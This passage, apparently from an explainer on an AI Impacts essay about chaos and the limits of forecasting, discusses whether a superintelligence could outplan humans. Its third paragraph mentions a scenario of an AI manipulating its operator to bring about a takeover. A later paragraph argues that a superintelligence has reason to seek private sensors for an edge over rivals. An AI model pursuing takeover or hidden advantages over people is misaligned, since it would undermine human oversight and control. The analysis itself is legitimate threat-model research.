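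A player who can act during the chaotic part needs even less foresight. If the player can see the ball to within 0.1 mm and nudge it between bounces, the error grows to only about 0.5 mm by the next disk. The player can then correct it, and repeating this can keep the ball between the disks indefinitely. By the data-rate theorem, this requires log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information per bounce. Fast, crude control also works on other unstable systems. For example, a rigid pendulum will balance upside down if a motor shakes its pivot quickly enough.

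AI Impacts accepts that chaotic systems can be controllable, provided the controller can act faster than errors grow and can counter every kind of disturbance that the chaos amplifies. Weather is difficult to control because its sensitivity to small disturbances, which some critics suggest must make it easy to steer with small nudges, also magnifies the forecaster's errors. If a nudge is smaller than the error in the estimate of the starting state, nobody can distinguish its effect in advance from the effect of the error. Today's estimates of that state are typically wrong by about 0.3 °C. Warming a layer of air 1 km thick and 1,000 km across by that much takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ joules, or most of the electricity the world uses in a day. Better measurements would allow smaller nudges, so sensors are as useful for controlling the weather as for predicting it.

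One objection in online discussion of the essay was that a capable system would choose a plan that did not depend on anything unpredictable. A city, for example, can protect itself from hurricanes by building sea walls and discouraging construction on the coast, without knowing when the next hurricane will come. AI Impacts agrees that designers of any kind tend to prefer arrangements with little chaos in them. Chaos does make a plan implausible if it depends on a long chain of accidents, such as an AI saying one odd sentence to its operator and thereby setting off events that end in its taking over the world. AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's worries about AI rest on such a story.

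Another reply is that the same argument would rule out much of what humans have already done. Humans face the same limits on prediction, yet they have cured diseases and travelled to the Moon. Nobody has shown that people have already found nearly everything predictable, or that no plan can avoid or control the rest, and both would have to be true for chaos to keep a superintelligence close to human level. The reply is convincing about what a superintelligence could do, but it doesn't change the limits on what it could forecast. Heninger and Johnson themselves write that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room to exceed human ability.

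### A low ceiling can still leave a large advantage

The limit on forecasts applies to everyone, but in a contest one side can still gain an advantage by forecasting better than its rival. In June 1944, Allied forecasters had weather reports from the Atlantic and predicted a short break in the storms for the 6th. German forecasters had few such reports and did not expect weather good enough for a landing. Neither side could have forecast the weather a month ahead, but the invasion did not depend on a forecast that early.

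Small advantages also add up when someone can use them often. A trader who wins 55% of even-money bets and stakes a tenth of their money each time will typically multiply that money about 150-fold over 1,000 bets. In a real market, other traders would notice and the odds would get worse, so the advantage lasts only while rivals lack the same information. A superintelligence therefore has a reason to want private sensors, even when they extend a forecast by only hours.

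A superintelligence's rivals can limit the damage it does. If they make decisions by tossing coins, an opponent who can't see the coins can't predict those decisions, and if they react quickly, they can undo an attack that nobody foresaw. But a superintelligence has advantages besides foresight. An AI that reacted faster than human pinball players and never got tired would beat them even if it couldn't predict any more bounces than they could.

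Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones, because detailed prediction fails and everyone falls back on rules of thumb. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They concluded that people using narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts makes a similar argument but doubts theirs, because finding good rules of thumb also takes skill. Charisma may also matter more for a mayor than for a doctor, which would explain the Swedish figures without involving chaos.

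Forecasts of world events offer a partial test. In 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicted that AI would gain little advantage over trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuasion. A response, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, lists these among predictions that have already proved false or soon will. Even if AI systems match the best human forecasters, that alone will not show whether both have reached a shared limit or AI is about to surpass people. If AI systems then remain no better than those forecasters for several years while improving at everything else, a shared limit will be the more likely explanation.
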